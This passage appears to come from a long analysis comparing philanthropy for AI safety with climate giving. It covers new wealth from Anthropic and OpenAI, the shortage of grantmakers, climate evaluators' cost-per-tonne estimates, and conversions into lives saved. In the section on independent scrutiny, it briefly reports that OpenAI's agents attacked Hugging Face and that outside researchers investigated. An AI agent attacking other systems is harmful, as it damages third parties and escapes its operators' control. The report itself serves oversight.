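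The new fund's 5% stake in Anthropic could be worth $75 billion, but it doesn't belong in the table because the fund's grants will be corporate money. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. Shareholders still have to approve it, and Anthropic hasn't said when the fund will pay anything out.

### The share AI safety would need

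If the new money comes to $37 billion a year, AI safety would need 32–50% of it to match all climate giving in 2024, or 16% to match foundations' climate giving alone. AI safety funders other than the OpenAI Foundation expect to give about $1.6 billion in 2026. If they keep giving that much each year, the shares needed fall to 27–45% and 12%.

Climate giving is also growing. The last column of this table assumes that foundations' climate giving rises by 10% a year, from $6 billion in 2024 to $8.8 billion in 2028.

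| New giving per year | All climate giving, 2024 | Foundations, 2024 | Foundations, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (Ransohoff's high case) | 12–18% | 6% | 9% |
| $54 billion (10% of November's total) | 22–34% | 11% | 16% |
| $37 billion (Ransohoff's main case) | 32–50% | 16% | 24% |
| $27 billion (5% of November's total) | 44–68% | 22% | 33% |
| $8 billion (1.5% of November's total) | over 100% | 74% | over 100% |

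The payout rate affects the result much more than the share prices do. Anthropic and OpenAI have gained a good deal of value since May, but that changes the result less than a drop in the payout rate from 10% to 5% would.

### What the new donors want to fund

The OpenAI Foundation lists three priorities: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Manifund reports that it is also developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects. Manifund estimates that the foundation will make $250 million in AI resilience grants in 2026, about a quarter of its planned spending. That is a generous estimate of the share for AI safety, since not all of the resilience work counts as AI safety.

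Anthropic's donors are harder to predict. Berger told Smith that he has "basically no idea" what they will bring, because they are a collection of individuals. KSL reports that charities in global health and animal welfare are hoping for their gifts. World Journal traces the founders' pledge to a January essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that people made rich by AI have a duty to deal with its economic consequences. A large part of the money could therefore go to supporting workers who lose their jobs to AI, which wouldn't count as AI safety giving.

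In 2025 about a third of Coefficient Giving's grants went to AI safety. Suppose Anthropic's donors give the same share to AI safety and the OpenAI Foundation keeps its share at a quarter. If both pay out 10% a year at the May valuations, AI safety would get $5.5 billion a year from the OpenAI Foundation and $5 billion from Anthropic's donors. With $1.6 billion from existing funders, the total would be about $12 billion a year. That is twice what foundations gave to climate in 2024 and a little above the bottom of the range for all climate giving.

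In a slow case, the OpenAI Foundation keeps giving $1 billion a year and Anthropic's donors give 1.5% of their $150 billion. AI safety funding then rises by only $1 billion, to $2.6 billion. Climate foundations would still give more than twice as much, and total climate giving would be five to seven times as large. The slow case is closer to what the donors have done so far, though the fast case may be closer to what they intend.

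Little of this wealth seems to be going to climate yet. SFF planned a climate round of $2–4 million for 2026, less than 0.1% of foundations' climate giving, but had published no recommendations by 1 November. Climate isn't among the OpenAI Foundation's named priorities, though Berger expects Anthropic's many individual donors to find plenty of existing charitable work appealing. If a tenth of the $37 billion went to climate, foundations' climate giving would rise by more than 60%, and AI safety would need 26% of the new money to match it instead of 16%.

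### Too few grantmakers and organisations

Ransohoff thinks American charities, which already receive about $600 billion a year, could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble. She worries that there may not be $50 billion of work that these particular donors would want to fund. Spending that much would take 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that spends about $10 million a year.

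AI safety is a far smaller field. Going from $1.85 billion to $12 billion would be a more than sixfold increase, whereas foundations' climate giving took five years to grow three and a half times. Coefficient Giving says staff time is already the main limit on what it can do. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It has also made larger grants, and most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026.

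A Coefficient Giving staff member recruiting for its AI teams in May estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, directing the extra $10.5 billion in the fast case would take 105 to 350 new grantmakers. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI teams, according to Manifund, and the OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three for AI resilience.

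Funders also recruit from one another. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its life sciences grants. Such a move helps one funder spend faster but slows down the other.

Larger grants save staff time, but they only work if organisations can use them. The fast case would require about 65 grants a year the size of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages staff at AI companies to leave and start their own projects. These staff tend to have high salaries and shares that are gaining value, so they give up a lot by leaving.

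When the recruiter described the shortage of grantmakers, a reader objected that at least five well-known AI safety groups could each use another $10 million. The recruiter accepted that good groups can be short of money and gave several reasons. A group may want other funders, or its extra work may be useful but below Coefficient Giving's standard. It may have received a grant recently, or still be waiting for someone to look at its budget. The last two reasons are due to limited staff time. A donor who already knows such a group could fund it without waiting for Coefficient Giving to hire anyone.

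The shortage of people also affects where the new money goes. Global health charities can often expand a programme that already works. Berger also notes that cuts to American foreign aid in 2025 removed roughly $40 billion a year, about as much as AI wealth might add, so donors in a hurry could spend large sums just replacing lost aid. A donor who would prefer to fund AI safety may still give mostly to health if AI safety groups can't use the money yet.

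### AI wealth and independent scrutiny

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, joined him. Redwood's grant came from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from a fortune made at Facebook. Future grants for such investigations may come from people whose wealth depends on the companies being investigated. TNW warns that if AI shares fall, there will be less money for checking AI companies just as the need for checks grows.

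The sums can change quickly. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.35 billion. On the first day of trading, the price fell from a high of $115 to close at $97.17, which cut the pledge's value by $24 billion, four times what foundations gave to climate in 2024. The Paypers reports that some prospective investors valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and that some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion in November.

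How much harm a crash would do depends on its cause. If AI products disappointed customers, companies might build less powerful systems, and there would be less to check. But if prices fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, TNW's warning would be right. Donors can protect their grantees by selling shares early, spreading the proceeds across other investments and paying several years of a grant at once. Anthropic's employees can't sell most of their shares before spring 2027, so the risk is greatest in the first years.

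The risk of a falling share price also gives donors who hold AI shares a conflict of interest. Suppose a donor who has pledged to give away 80% of $10 billion in Anthropic shares funds a campaign for mandatory outside inspections. If the new law lowers the share price by 5%, the donor loses $500 million, of which $400 million would have gone to charity. The donor could then oppose the law for the seemingly charitable reason that it would leave less money for malaria nets or cancer research. Anthropic's founders also run the company, so if they fund a group that criticises Anthropic, that group is criticising its own funders.

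Funders can limit the problem in several ways. Coefficient Giving, for example, donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which removes its own stake in those firms but not the stakes of the donors it advises. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Coefficient Giving's present funding supports his claim, but the claim would be harder to believe if Anthropic's founders supplied most of the budget.

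Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. The rule protects its independence but excludes it from much of the new wealth, so it can grow only if other people give more. As a different safeguard, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund won't pay for lobbying or political contributions. That prevents Anthropic from using the fund to buy political influence, but groups lobbying for stricter AI laws will need other donors for that work.

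### Giving now or waiting

A donor with $1 million could give it to AI safety now or invest it and see what the new donors do. Under logarithmic returns, if AI safety giving rises from $1.85 billion to $12 billion (the fast case), the next dollar will do about 15% as much good as it does today. If giving rises to $2.6 billion (the slow case), it will do about 70% as much. Two years of investment returns at 7% would add only 14% to the gift. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the donor expects to find a project at least 1.2 times as good as today's options in the slow case, or almost six times as good in the fast case.

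These factors are probably too high, because new money will also fund new organisations and give later donors more to choose from, as GiveWell's extra researchers did in global health. But AI safety would grow faster from a smaller base, so new organisations may not form quickly enough to use the money.

Reich argues for giving quickly based on what AI donors believe. If AI brings material abundance within 10 or 20 years, as they expect, fewer causes will need charity by then, so a donor who shares that view should spend most of the money before it happens. A donor who doubts the forecast has less reason to hurry.

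The strongest reason to wait is lack of knowledge. A donor who can't yet tell a good AI safety group from a weak one may choose better after six months of study or with an adviser's help. Waiting for the new donors to give first is harder to justify, because many of them will rely on the same few advisers, and the best small projects may already be funded by then.

Two kinds of work stand out for a donor who gives now. One is preparing the field to spend well, for example by training grantmakers or paying a founder's first salary. The other is scrutiny of AI companies by groups that refuse the companies' money, because those groups will need outside donors no matter how rich the field becomes.

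An organisation shouldn't take on long-term costs in the hope that Anthropic's employees will cover them later. The pledges are uncertain, and FTX's grantees were left short when they made similar plans. An 18-month grant would fund a group until after spring 2027 and OpenAI's planned listing, when the group will know more about how much it can raise.

If *k* is equal and climate giving stays at $15 billion, the new money also reduces AI safety's advantage over climate from about 8 times in 2026 to about 6 in the slow case and 1.2 in the fast one. At 1.2, even a slight preference for climate on other grounds would be enough to favor it. A donor who cares about both causes and expects the fast case could give to AI safety this year and to climate once the new money has arrived.

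## How evaluators choose climate charities

An AI safety grant should be compared with the best climate grant available, since a donor doesn't have to fund the average one. Two evaluators specialise in looking for the best climate grants. Founders Pledge runs a Climate Fund that anyone can give to. Giving Green publishes a yearly list of recommended charities and runs a similar fund. They use different methods, but both have backed the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), an American group that campaigns for a wide range of low-carbon technologies.

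### The Founders Pledge method

Founders Pledge prefers advocacy to paying for emission cuts directly, because advocates can affect much larger sums than donors have. Ackva and colleagues estimate that society spends about 200 times as much on climate as philanthropy does. The value of an advocacy grant depends on how much it improves that spending. If a $1 million grant makes $200 million of that spending 1% more effective, the gain is $2 million.

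Evaluators also favour innovation. Founders Pledge's *Climate change report* (2020) favours advocacy for low-carbon technologies that other funders neglect. Developing countries will need far more energy, and American or European policy can help cut their emissions too by making these technologies cheap. Ackva and colleagues expect Europe to produce 5% or less of future emissions, so they value European climate policy mainly for its effects elsewhere.

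Founders Pledge also looks for work that donors avoid for reasons unrelated to its merits. Its *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should triple* points out that 31 countries have promised to triple nuclear power by 2050, while philanthropy has lagged behind.

These advantages multiply, so a few moderate ones can produce a very low cost per tonne. As an invented example, suppose $1 million for tree planting avoids 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at $20 a tonne. If advocacy does 10 times as much per dollar, a technology that spreads abroad triples the effect, and working in a neglected area doubles it, the same $1 million avoids 3 million tonnes, at about $0.33 a tonne.

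The multipliers can also work against each other. Nuclear power has attracted more political support since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which makes advocacy easier but also less neglected. Ackva and colleagues argue that a rule such as "fund what is neglected" can't settle such cases, so they try to estimate the size of each effect.

They did this in November 2025 for the political risks facing climate work in the United States. Each discount in the table is the share of a grant's expected value that the risk removes.

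| Risk | Discount and range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Congress cuts energy innovation budgets | 32% (12–61%) | Cuts of 28% in the House proposal and 55% in the president's request |
| Congress passes few laws | 43% (20–60%) | 36 bills by November 2025, about half the usual pace |
| Agencies lose staff | 30% (10–50%) | Energy Department staff down about 20% |
| The administration cancels awards | 30% (15–60%) | About 15% cancelled, and up to 60% if an unconfirmed list proved right |

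Much of this is judgement. The 30% for cancelled awards, for example, is a best guess between two very different numbers.

Ackva and colleagues also list which risks affect each kind of advocacy. Multiplying the relevant discounts leaves 57% of the value of work on permitting reform, which would speed up approval of power lines and energy projects. Work that relies on existing innovation budgets keeps 33%, and campaigns for new innovation laws keep 19%. Multiplying the discounts assumes that the risks are independent. If they overlapped completely, only the largest discount would apply, and campaigns for new innovation laws would keep 57%.

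A large discount doesn't necessarily mean that a donor should stop funding work in a country. Ackva and colleagues compare a guaranteed $1 with a bet that could pay $10. If the chance of winning falls from a half to a third, the bet's expected value falls from $5 to $3.33, but it is still the better choice.

### Preparing for failed climate policy

Founders Pledge gives extra weight to projects that would still work if climate policy went badly. It reasons that damage rises faster than temperature, so avoiding a tonne of emissions prevents more harm in a very hot world. It calls its approach "robust diversification", which means choosing grants that don't all fail together and paying special attention to the worst outcomes.

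The next table compares two imaginary grants. It assumes that climate policy is equally likely to go well or badly, and that a tonne of emissions does twice as much harm if policy goes badly.

| | Tonnes avoided if policy goes well | Tonnes avoided if policy goes badly | Average tonnes | Average, weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 10 million | 2 million | 6 million | 7 million |
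| Grant B | 4 million | 7 million | 5.5 million | 9 million |

Grant A avoids more tonnes on average, but grant B prevents more harm. With these figures, B is better only if the chance of policy going badly is above 37.5%.

Ackva and colleagues cite CATF as an example of an organisation that prepares for several futures. It invested early in advanced nuclear power, geothermal energy and carbon capture. These technologies could matter most if wind and solar power reach practical limits or an unfriendly government takes office.

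### The portfolio Founders Pledge recommends

Ackva and colleagues choose regions by how much each can help cut global emissions and by whether its political risks are correlated with those elsewhere. They don't give percentages for dividing a donor's money.

| Region | Reason for interest | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Major influence on new technology, but severe political risk | Permitting, innovation policy, and nuclear and geothermal power |
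| European Union | About €700 billion for climate and environment in the proposed 2028–2034 budget | Defending existing policy, funding innovation, broadening political support |
| China | Largest emitter, but gets less than 6% of climate philanthropy | Replacing coal boilers with clean heat sources at existing plants |
| Japan and South Korea | Strong industry, but about 0.2–1.1% of climate philanthropy | Grants still under study |
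| South and Southeast Asia | About 30% of the world's emissions until 2100 | Avoiding decades of emissions from new coal plants |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6.5–8% of future emissions that policy can affect | Mostly adaptation and access to energy |

Permitting reform could avoid about 2.8 billion tonnes of US emissions by 2035. That is roughly three quarters of the effect once expected from the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's main climate law. But Ackva and colleagues doubt that Congress will pass a comprehensive bill soon.

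They consider China the most promising hedge because it may expand its clean industries when the United States retreats. They also think Europe is a better hedge than it was before the 2024 American election. That judgement is less certain, because they acknowledge that Donald Trump's victory strengthened opponents of climate policy in Europe.

Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment* (2025) reports that the Climate Fund granted $38.85 million in 2025, usually rounded to $40 million, and plans to grant at least another $40 million in 2026. The fund had $50.5 million left at the end of 2025. Its policy is to spend everything above $10 million within a year of receiving it, so it could carry out the 2026 plan without new donations.

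The fund's actual grants are more concentrated than the recommended portfolio. DEPLOY/US, which supports right-of-centre climate groups, received $22.8 million, or 59% of the 2025 total. Together with grants to the Innovation Initiative, the Energy Futures Initiative and Clean Tomorrow, this brings the American share to at least 74%. Coal plant conversion in Asia received $5 million, about 13%, and two European projects received $1.7 million, about 4%.

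Supporting conservative groups is a hedge too, because Republicans who ignore other climate groups may listen to them. As of late 2024, right-of-centre climate and energy groups were receiving only about $30 million a year. If DEPLOY/US spends the $22.8 million grant evenly over three years, it will raise their funding by about a quarter, making them less neglected when the next donor considers them.

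### Giving Green's criteria and recommendations

Giving Green judges climate work by scale, feasibility and funding need. In an explanation for the charity rating site Charity Navigator, it says it asks whether the work could change a whole system, whether the strategy is likely to succeed, and whether the charity would raise the money anyway.

It first identifies strategies, such as reducing emissions from aviation, and assesses them against the criteria before applying the criteria to charities. It then makes a long list of organisations, evaluates specific funding opportunities and publishes its recommendations. A charity with an impressive record may not be recommended if it works on a lower-priority strategy.

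Giving Green's *List of Top Climate Nonprofits* has five recommendations for 2025–2026:

| Charity | What it does |
|---|---|
| Clean Air Task Force | Promotes low-carbon technologies, including deep geothermal energy and zero-carbon fuels |
| Future Cleantech Architects | Researches clean technology for heavy industry and aviation, and advises on European policy |
| Good Food Institute | Works to make alternatives to meat and dairy cheaper and better |
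| Opportunity Green | Uses law, advocacy and industry coalitions to cut aviation and shipping emissions |
| Project InnerSpace | Tries to lower the financial risk of new geothermal projects |

The list is alphabetical, so CATF's place at the top doesn't mean Giving Green ranks it first. Giving Green revises the list every year, so a donor should check for a newer one before giving.

Giving Green directed $26.9 million in 2025 to the five charities and 30 grantees of its fund, according to its *High-Impact Climate Donations in 2026* (2026). Its priorities for 2026 include steel, cement, food, carbon removal, and electricity in India and Indonesia. It planned no new aviation or shipping grants that year because it had already made several two-year grants. A charity can therefore go without a new grant in a given year even if it has done nothing wrong.

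Giving Green and Founders Pledge favour policy and new technology over buying emission cuts. Giving Green's *Top climate nonprofits* claims that such work can be ten times as effective as the best direct projects, including carbon offsets. Both evaluators have also moved towards Asia and support geothermal energy and cleaner heavy industry.

Giving Green and Founders Pledge have long agreed on CATF. Ethical Marketing News' *CATF named most effective climate organization* reports that Giving Green has recommended CATF every year since 2020 and granted it $4 million over two years in its latest round. Founders Pledge funded CATF again in 2025, to defend federal spending on clean energy. The two endorsements aren't fully independent, because the evaluators reason in similar ways and Giving Green has cited Founders Pledge's cost estimates for CATF.

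Evaluators differ in what they want a recommendation to do. Giving Green has explained that it looks for good options in several categories as well as for the most cost-effective charity, because it wants to reach donors who would never choose the narrower kind of advocacy that Founders Pledge preferred at the time. A donor who wants to cut the most emissions per dollar should therefore ask Giving Green which of its recommendations it expects to do best.

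Together the two evaluators directed about $66 million in 2025, equal to 1.1% of what foundations gave to climate in 2024. The climate gifts that compete most directly with AI safety grants are therefore a small part of climate philanthropy. Many of the chosen charities have other large donors, so the small total doesn't mean they are short of money.

### The Clean Air Task Force calculation

In 2018 Founders Pledge estimated that CATF's future projects would avoid greenhouse gas emissions at about $0.29 a tonne, with a range from $0.03 in the optimistic case to $5.50 in the pessimistic one. On that estimate, a $1 million gift would avoid 3.4 million tonnes, with a range of about 180,000 to 31 million.

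Founders Pledge made a separate estimate for a past CATF campaign supporting 45Q, a federal tax credit that pays companies for each tonne of carbon dioxide they capture and store. Founders Pledge put the cost of CATF's contribution at $0.11 a tonne, even after assuming a 50% chance that the credit would have no effect.

The next table shows how such a calculation works. Apart from the 50%, the inputs are invented.

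| Step | Input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes avoided if the policy works | 200 million | 200 million |
| Probability that it works | 50% | 100 million |
| Increase in the chance of passage from the whole campaign | 20 percentage points | 20 million |
| CATF's share of the credit | 25% | 5 million |
| Cost of CATF's work | $1.5 million | **$0.30 a tonne** |

The third and fourth inputs are the hardest to check, and small disagreements about them have a large effect on the result.

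| Changed assumption | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| CATF deserves 5% of the credit | $1.50 |
| The campaign raised the chance of passage by 2 points | $3.00 |
| Both of the above | $15.00 |
| Congress repeals the policy after half the tonnes | $0.60 |
| A 25% chance that the policy adds 100 million tonnes | $0.40 |

The last row reflects a dispute over how the credit affects coal plants. CATF supported $85 a tonne for a later version of the credit. At that rate, a coal plant that captures 80% of its emissions could earn nearly seven cents per kilowatt-hour. Critics say this could keep open plants that wind or solar power would otherwise replace. Giving Green considered that unlikely on a large scale and valued carbon capture mainly for industries such as cement. Founders Pledge allowed for the possibility that the credit would have no effect, but not that it would raise emissions.

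The $0.29 figure covers only the donor's money. Society's full cost of avoiding a tonne would also include what taxpayers pay for the credit and companies pay for the equipment. Giving Green estimates that rerouting 5–10% of flights could prevent 80% of the warming from aircraft vapour trails at about $1.75 a tonne, but this is the cost of rerouting the flights rather than the cost to a donor. A charity trying to persuade airlines to reroute them might spend much less per tonne, or much more if the airlines refused.

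Founders Pledge no longer considers its 2018 estimate of $0.29 reliable. Johannes Ackva, who manages the Climate Fund, has said that the 2018 analysis greatly understated the uncertainty in both directions. He describes such calculations as illustrations of how advocacy can work, and says none of the fund's grants depended on the 45Q estimate. The fund has since published few such calculations. In 2026 a critic asked Founders Pledge to retract the 2018 figure, but it ended the exchange without doing so.

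The political discounts from 2025 suggest that the 2018 estimate of $0.29 a tonne would be higher today, at about $0.50 for permitting reform and $1.50 for new innovation laws. These adjustments are rough because the 2018 estimate already allowed for some failures. A donor who wants to convert tonnes into lives should use the whole range from $0.03 to $5.50 a tonne, and try a higher cost as well.

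### Objections to the estimates

Credit for policy wins is hard to assign. In 2025 Founders Pledge gave DEPLOY/US $1 million to coordinate eight conservative groups in defence of the Loan Programs Office, a federal lender for new energy technology. Congress kept the office and gave it $1 billion for a new financing programme. If the grant raised the chance of that outcome by five percentage points, it secured $50 million in expected funding, but if it raised the chance by only a tenth of a point, it secured $1 million, the same amount as the grant. Founders Pledge cites an article by the head of one conservative group as evidence that the campaign mattered, but the same article shows that the energy secretary already supported the office.

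A European example is weaker. Founders Pledge began funding the EU Climate Innovation Hub in April 2025 and reports that the grant is already producing results, because two European Commission plans reflect the hub's priorities. The Commission published both plans in February 2025, so the April grant can't have caused them. The hub's members may have influenced the plans with other funding, which would be a reason to trust their skill but not evidence of what this grant achieved.

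Founders Pledge's general defence of uncertain estimates is that a charity whose impact is uncertain may be a large success as well as a failure. A donor who insists on clear proof that a charity caused a result will mostly fund direct projects, whose costs per tonne are easier to check but usually higher. This is a good reason to accept uncertain estimates, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is right.

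**Multipliers may be too high or overlap.** If each of the three multipliers in the tree-planting example were 1.5 times too high, the final result would be 3.4 times too high. The errors can also be linked. For example, a technology may be neglected because it is hard to advance.

In a 2026 dispute over nuclear power, an outside critic argued that the main obstacle to new reactors is cost, which advocacy for public support or easier licensing does little to reduce. Ackva, writing alongside Giving Green, replied that costs depend partly on policy and on whether a country has kept its suppliers and skilled workers. He also argued that China and India matter more for future emissions than the American electricity market. His reply makes a stronger case for advocacy in Asia than in the United States, where the lost suppliers and skills would take years to rebuild.

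The critic also claimed that nuclear power dominated the evaluators' grants. Ackva replied that by the critic's broad definition, which includes "nuclear-adjacent" work, about 50% of his fund's grants would count as nuclear, but 49% would also count as geothermal. Most of the grants supported several technologies at once. Giving Green said the nuclear share of its grants had fallen from 17.5% of $570,000 in 2023 to 1.7% of $18.15 million in 2025. The dollar amount still roughly tripled, from about $100,000 to $310,000.

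**Governments can repeal policies.** If a law would avoid the same number of tonnes of emissions each year for ten years, but has a 50% chance of repeal after the third year, its expected effect falls by 35% and its cost rises from $0.30 to $0.46 a tonne. A mistake about who deserves credit for the law would change the estimate much more. Repeal does more damage when most of the benefit comes late, as with a programme that spends its first years building factories.

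Ackva and colleagues reply that laws are harder to repeal than to pass. They estimate that the United States repealed only about half of its climate policy and funding in 2025, leaving more in place than in early 2021. Some benefits, such as cheaper batteries, also outlast the laws that produced them.

**Evaluators rarely check their forecasts afterwards.** Founders Pledge does publish updates. After it gave $1 million to the Energy for Growth Hub in 2023, the hub went from rating 12 countries on how openly they publish electricity contracts to rating 23. Ghana then launched sub-Saharan Africa's first public register of such contracts and passed a law requiring competitive procurement. These are concrete results, but the update gives no estimate of the emissions avoided or of what Ghana would have done without the grant.

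Giving Green's claims about its own fundraising need similar checks. It reports that each dollar spent on its operations has led to about $25.90 in donations to climate charities. A donor would need to know how much of that money would have gone to the same charities anyway.

No independent organisation appears to have audited either evaluator's past forecasts. Public criticism is the closest substitute, and it has had some effect. After the nuclear dispute, Giving Green planned to add reactor costs to its research as a counterargument, clarify the source of one figure, and restore a discussion of nuclear power's risks and benefits that it had accidentally left out. It also promised to record the omission on its public list of mistakes.

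A useful audit would sample grants from five years ago, including those that failed, compare the expected policy changes with what happened, and ask officials with no ties to the grantees what caused the outcomes. A donor can ask either evaluator for two or three such cases before giving.

### Evaluations of AI safety organisations

AI safety has no established equivalent of a published cost per tonne. Donors rely mostly on grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving, Longview, SFF and Founders Pledge, which differ in how much they publish. AI safety donors can find expert recommendations, but they have less published reasoning to check than climate donors do. The greater detail in climate evaluations makes their estimates easier to criticise, but it doesn't mean that climate charities are better.

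## Putting climate and AI safety results in one unit

Climate evaluators count tonnes of carbon dioxide, while AI safety funders use basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of the probability of a catastrophe. A donor can convert both into expected deaths averted, where a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 people counts as 100 deaths averted. An estimate for a particular gift already reflects how crowded the field is, so multiplying it by the ratio of funding between the two fields would count neglectedness twice.

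### From dollars to tonnes to deaths

A donor can divide a climate gift by its cost per tonne to get the tonnes of emissions avoided, then multiply those tonnes by the deaths each tonne causes to get the deaths averted.

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates the deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide by adding temperature-related deaths to DICE-2016, a widely used model of the world economy and climate. In its central estimate, every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 cause one extra death by 2100. That is about what 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes.

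Bressler surveyed 100 studies and chose the three that came closest to his criteria, which included covering the whole world and accounting for people adapting to heat. He used them to fit a curve linking warming to the death rate. For each year, he multiplied three numbers: the extra warming from one tonne, the rise in the death rate per degree at that year's temperature, and the deaths that would have happened anyway. The sum over all years to 2100 is the mortality cost of carbon.

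Deaths rise much more steeply at higher temperatures. Below 2 °C of warming, climate change causes around 100,000 extra deaths a year, but at 4 °C it causes more than 4 million. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 therefore cause five deaths between 2046 and 2050, but 40 between 2096 and 2100.

The central estimate assumes 4.1 °C of warming by 2100. If strong climate policy holds warming to 2.4 °C, 10,000 tonnes cause 1.07 deaths, less than half as many as in the central estimate. Interpolating linearly between the two gives about 1.5 deaths at 3 °C. The difference supports Founders Pledge's view that avoiding a tonne matters more if climate policy fails.

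The table applies both estimates to a $1 million gift. The first, second and fourth rows use Founders Pledge's 2018 range for the Clean Air Task Force.

| Cost per tonne | Tonnes avoided | Deaths averted at 4.1 °C | Deaths averted at 2.4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | 33 million | 7,500 | 3,600 |
| $0.29 | 3.4 million | 780 | 370 |
| $1 | 1 million | 226 | 107 |
| $5.50 | 180,000 | 41 | 19 |
| $10 | 100,000 | 23 | 11 |
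| $100 | 10,000 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The number of deaths per tonne is also uncertain. Bressler's high estimate is three times his central one. His low estimate is negative, meaning an extra tonne would prevent deaths. That could happen if milder winters save more people than hotter summers kill.

The central estimate is probably too low because it leaves out deaths from infectious disease, war, hunger and floods, as well as the lives that cleaner air would save when a coal plant closes. It also stops at 2100, although much of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries.

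The number of deaths a grant averts depends partly on when it cuts emissions. A law that takes effect in 2035 avoids later emissions, which have fewer years to cause deaths before the count stops. Most of the deaths in Bressler's estimate come late in the century, when methane emitted today will have largely broken down. A donor who multiplies methane cuts by 86, the factor for warming over 20 years, and then applies Bressler's figure will therefore overestimate the deaths averted.

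In *Estimates of Country Level Temperature-Related Mortality Damage*, Bressler, Moore and colleagues (2021) later estimated the link between temperature and deaths country by country. A tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so these estimates matter mainly to a donor who cares where the deaths occur.

### The same tonnes in money

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of CO2. DICE-2016 puts it at $37. Including Bressler's estimate of deaths from warming raises it to $258, or $158 if warming stays at 2.4 °C. At $258, a $1 million gift prevents $258 million of damage if avoiding a tonne costs $1, and $2.6 million if it costs $100. At $37, the same gift prevents only $370,000 of damage at $100 a tonne, which is less than the amount given.

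Most of the increase depends on the value placed on a life. Bressler values a year of life at four times average world consumption, or about $48,000, wherever the person lives. Halving that value lowers the social cost to $177, and doubling it raises the cost to $414. The Climate Impact Lab, one of his three sources, put the cost of deaths alone at $38 a tonne. It counted lost years rather than lost lives and gave more weight to people in richer regions. When it valued all lives equally, its figure rose about fourfold, to $149.

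Measuring results in money also includes costs that a count of deaths leaves out. Suppose capturing a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $85, the amount the 45Q tax credit can pay. Society then gains $173 a tonne if the social cost of carbon is $258, but loses $48 if it is $37. The donor's cost per tonne would be the same in both cases.

### From dollars to basis points to lives

About 8 billion people are alive, so reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If that costs $1 billion, a $1 million gift saves 800 lives.

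The cost of a basis point is the difficult part to estimate. This example uses invented inputs to show how a donor could estimate it for a research programme on controlling AI systems.

| Step | Input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction | 2% | 200 basis points |
| Share of that risk from failures the research addresses | 25% | 50 basis points |
| Reduction in that share if companies use the method | 2% | 1 basis point |
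| Chance that the programme leads companies to use it | 10% | 0.1 basis points |
| Cost of the programme | $100 million | **$1 billion per basis point** |

If the chance of extinction is 0.2% and the method removes 0.2% of the relevant risk, the cost per life saved rises a hundredfold, and the gift saves eight lives instead of 800. Nobody has data that rules out either set of assumptions.

This estimate also has to account for shared credit. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that success requires. If the research group, an AI company and a regulator all have to act, the group would get a third of the credit, and the estimate for the gift would fall to about 270 lives saved. A donor who makes this adjustment for AI should make it for climate too, as the earlier Clean Air Task Force example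 did.

There are few published dollar figures for a basis point of risk reduction. The best-known collection is a forum discussion, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021). It covers all existential risks, including engineered diseases, so it is only an indirect guide to AI risk.

| Cost of one basis point | Where the figure comes from | Lives saved by $1 million |
|---|---|---|
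| $34–340 million | Assumes such grants do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants | 2,400–24,000 |
| $100 million | Price the author would pay for well-supported work | 8,000 |
| $1 billion | A commenter's gut estimate | 800 |
| $3.5 billion | Price that matches saving a life for $5,000 | 230 |
| $20 billion | Cautious figure for faster responses to new diseases | 40 |

Most of these figures are what people would be willing to pay for a basis point, not what one has cost anyone. The top row can't help a donor compare causes, because the commenter who calculated it started by assuming how much better the grants were than global health grants. Converting the answer back into lives only recovers that assumption. The commenter warned readers that this was the wrong method.

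The $20 billion in the bottom row comes from an interview with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She meant it as a floor for what the last dollar could achieve, and thought AI work was more cost-effective. The thread's author called the original estimates "very not robust" in 2022 and leaned towards higher costs.

A donor can test any estimate of the cost of removing a basis point of risk against the field's budget. If the cost is $100 million, AI safety giving of $1.85 billion a year removes 18.5 basis points a year, or about 93 in five years. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 1%, or 100 basis points, would have to believe that five years of grants could remove nearly all of it. A few exceptional grants might achieve that cost, but it is very hard to accept as an average. If the cost is $1 billion per basis point, the same five years of giving would remove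 about nine basis points.

### The break-even point

The climate gift does more good when the AI gift reduces the risk by less than the amount in the last column. The table is based on 4.1 °C of warming and, for the AI gift, counts only people alive today.

| Climate cost per tonne | Break-even cost of a basis point | Break-even risk reduction from $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | $106 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
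| $0.29 | $1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| $1 | $3.5 billion | 1 in 35 million |
| $5.50 | $19 billion | 1 in 195 million |
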